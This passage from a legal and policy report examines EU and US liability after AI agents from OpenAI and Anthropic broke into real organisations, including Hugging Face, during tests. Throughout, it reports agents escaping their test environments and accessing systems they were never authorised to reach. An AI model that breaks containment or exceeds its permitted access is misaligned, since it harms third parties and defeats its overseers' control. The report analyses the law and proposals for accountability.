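Banks and hospitals have firmer obligations under two older EU laws, which were written without cyber-capable models in mind. Under Article 28 of DORA, a firm that relies on a technology supplier remains fully responsible for its own obligations. The ECB reminded banks of this in July.

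DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems, and have an exit plan for suppliers that support critical functions. A bank using Fable for such a function would have needed that plan on 12 June, when the US order took the model offline.

NIS2 is a directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. Each country implements it through national law, so the details differ. Organisations must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and their boards must approve and oversee the measures. After a significant incident, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

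If the hospital group were in the EU, it would probably have no Article 26 duties for a model that reads its security logs. Under NIS2, it would still have to assess the vendor as a supplier and report a significant incident within 24 hours, whether an intruder, a careless contractor or its own AI agent caused it.

These laws leave out many organisations. The online shop with the missing check is not a financial firm and is probably too small to fall under NIS2. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, would require it to protect its customers' personal data but does not set out how it should supervise an agent.

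### The Commission's first inquiries

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluation, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover. It can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

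The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. On 31 July officials told Reuters that the Commission was talking to both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission confirmed its first formal requests for information in September but did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient.

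Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. It also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

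### The dispute over research

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what they were doing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over them.

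Article 2(6) looks like the weaker defence, because a commercial vendor usually develops a model to sell it. Article 2(8) is more promising for the companies, but it covers only models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, so Article 2(8) could cover the prototype but not Sol if Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time.

The exemption in the same article does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's test appears to fall outside that definition because OpenAI had meant it to stay inside such an environment, even though an agent that breaks into a real company has acted in the real world.

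The Commission can also rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The word "development" supports this reading, because it would add little if everything before a model's release were exempt. However, an exemption in Article 2 normally limits every duty that follows it.

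Seven months before the break-ins, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the problem in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). He analysed four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally, along with the objections, and found the exception for scientific research particularly complex.

The timing of the attack on Hugging Face could also affect whether the Commission can fine OpenAI. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026, after the attack had ended on 13 July. OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct in July. The Commission's case would be stronger if it found that poor controls had continued into August. No court has ruled on either point.

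### American rules for developers

In the United States, the nearest equivalents to the AI Act are state laws. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover frontier model safety and mainly regulate developers, so they offer little guidance to a hospital that buys access to a model. As enacted, SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Most corporate break-ins would fall far below those thresholds.

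On 2 June 2026, the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Executive orders mainly direct federal agencies and need a statute behind them to bind a private company. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to restrict Fable.

On the day of the executive order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called on Congress to turn the state laws' common requirements into a federal framework that would override state rules on the same risks. Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, pay for a yearly independent audit and protect unreleased models from theft. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

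OpenAI would gain from having a single set of rules and no regulator that could keep a model off the market, as the European Commission can. But the company also opposed "blanket safe harbors", which would protect developers from liability if they met certain conditions. Without such protection, victims could still sue a developer that had passed every audit.

The proposal asked companies to report critical incidents "involving deployed models". Read narrowly, that wording would have excluded the unreleased prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face a month later. The proposal also contained little about deployers beyond a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier models. In October OpenAI proposed dividing duties more widely, among developers, hosts, deployers and users. A separate category for hosts would be useful because many customers access models through cloud companies.

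### If an outsider misuses a hosted model

Regulators' fines don't compensate the organisation whose systems an attacker damaged. To recover its losses, the victim usually has to sue someone.

The attacker is clearly liable. Most criminal laws require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, as Just Security explains, and a person who directs a model to break into a server does so knowingly. But the attacker may be a foreign spy or an anonymous criminal, so the victim may try to hold the vendor liable instead.

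Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawsuits over rogue agents would most likely depend on negligence, meaning the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The victim of an attack by an outsider who misused the model would probably make a similar claim. The vendor could point to its filters and monitoring, and argue that the attacker's decision caused the damage. The victim would have a better case if the vendor had known about a serious jailbreak for weeks or had ignored alerts about the attacker's account.

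Vendors' threat reports could count against them, because each published case of misuse makes similar misuse easier to foresee. It would be unfortunate if this led vendors to publish less. A customer who left an API key in public code might also face a claim if a thief used the key in an attack.

A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damage to private property or the destruction of personal files. A company whose payment system went down would still have to rely on national law.

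No court appears to have decided whether a vendor is liable for an outsider's cyberattack with its hosted model.

### If an approved customer goes too far

A vendor can approve a security firm to use its model, but only the owner of a target system can authorise an attack on that system. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main American hacking law, covers access "without authorization" and access that "exceeds authorized access", according to PYMNTS. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase to mean entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user.

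Suppose a client lets a penetration tester attack its web server, and the tester knowingly goes on to the payroll database, which is off limits. The tester could be liable under the CFAA. If the tester instead copies and sells customer files that the contract allowed them to open, the CFAA probably doesn't apply after *Van Buren*, though other laws do.

The case is harder if the firm's agent moves to a stranger's server on its own. The firm can say it never intended this, which could defeat a CFAA claim. A negligence claim would focus on what the firm controlled, such as which addresses the agent could reach and whether anyone was monitoring it. A firm that had ignored the vendor's advice to isolate the agent would find it hard to show that it took reasonable care.

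The vendor's terms make the customer responsible for staying within its authorisation, but a third party who never agreed to those terms can sue the vendor as well as the customer. The vendor would have a reasonably good defence if it had checked the customer properly and seen nothing suspicious. American judges have begun to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to disputes over AI agents, but none appears to have ruled on a verified-access customer that exceeded its permission.

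### If a vendor's own agent breaks in

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it can't argue that a customer should have supervised them. Even so, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a poor fit because it requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly broke in as the agents did would be committing a crime, but the question becomes more complex when an autonomous agent does it.

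A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that negligence may fit better, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety classifiers and ran models with offensive abilities in an environment that failed to contain them. This argument is strong because it depends on decisions people made before the test began. British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm.

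On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a California rule, in force since January, that prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

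LASST faces two obstacles. The computer crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, and removing one defence doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The new rule also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's, so Hugging Face would be in a much better position to sue.

The Californian rule also applies to deployers. If a bank in San Francisco gave an agent an open internet connection and the agent damaged another company's systems, the bank could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and its records of approvals, network limits and shutdown drills would be its best evidence.

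Prosecutors had brought no criminal charges over OpenAI's agents by mid-October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*), though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). No court has yet decided whether a vendor is liable when its own agent breaks into a system without instructions.
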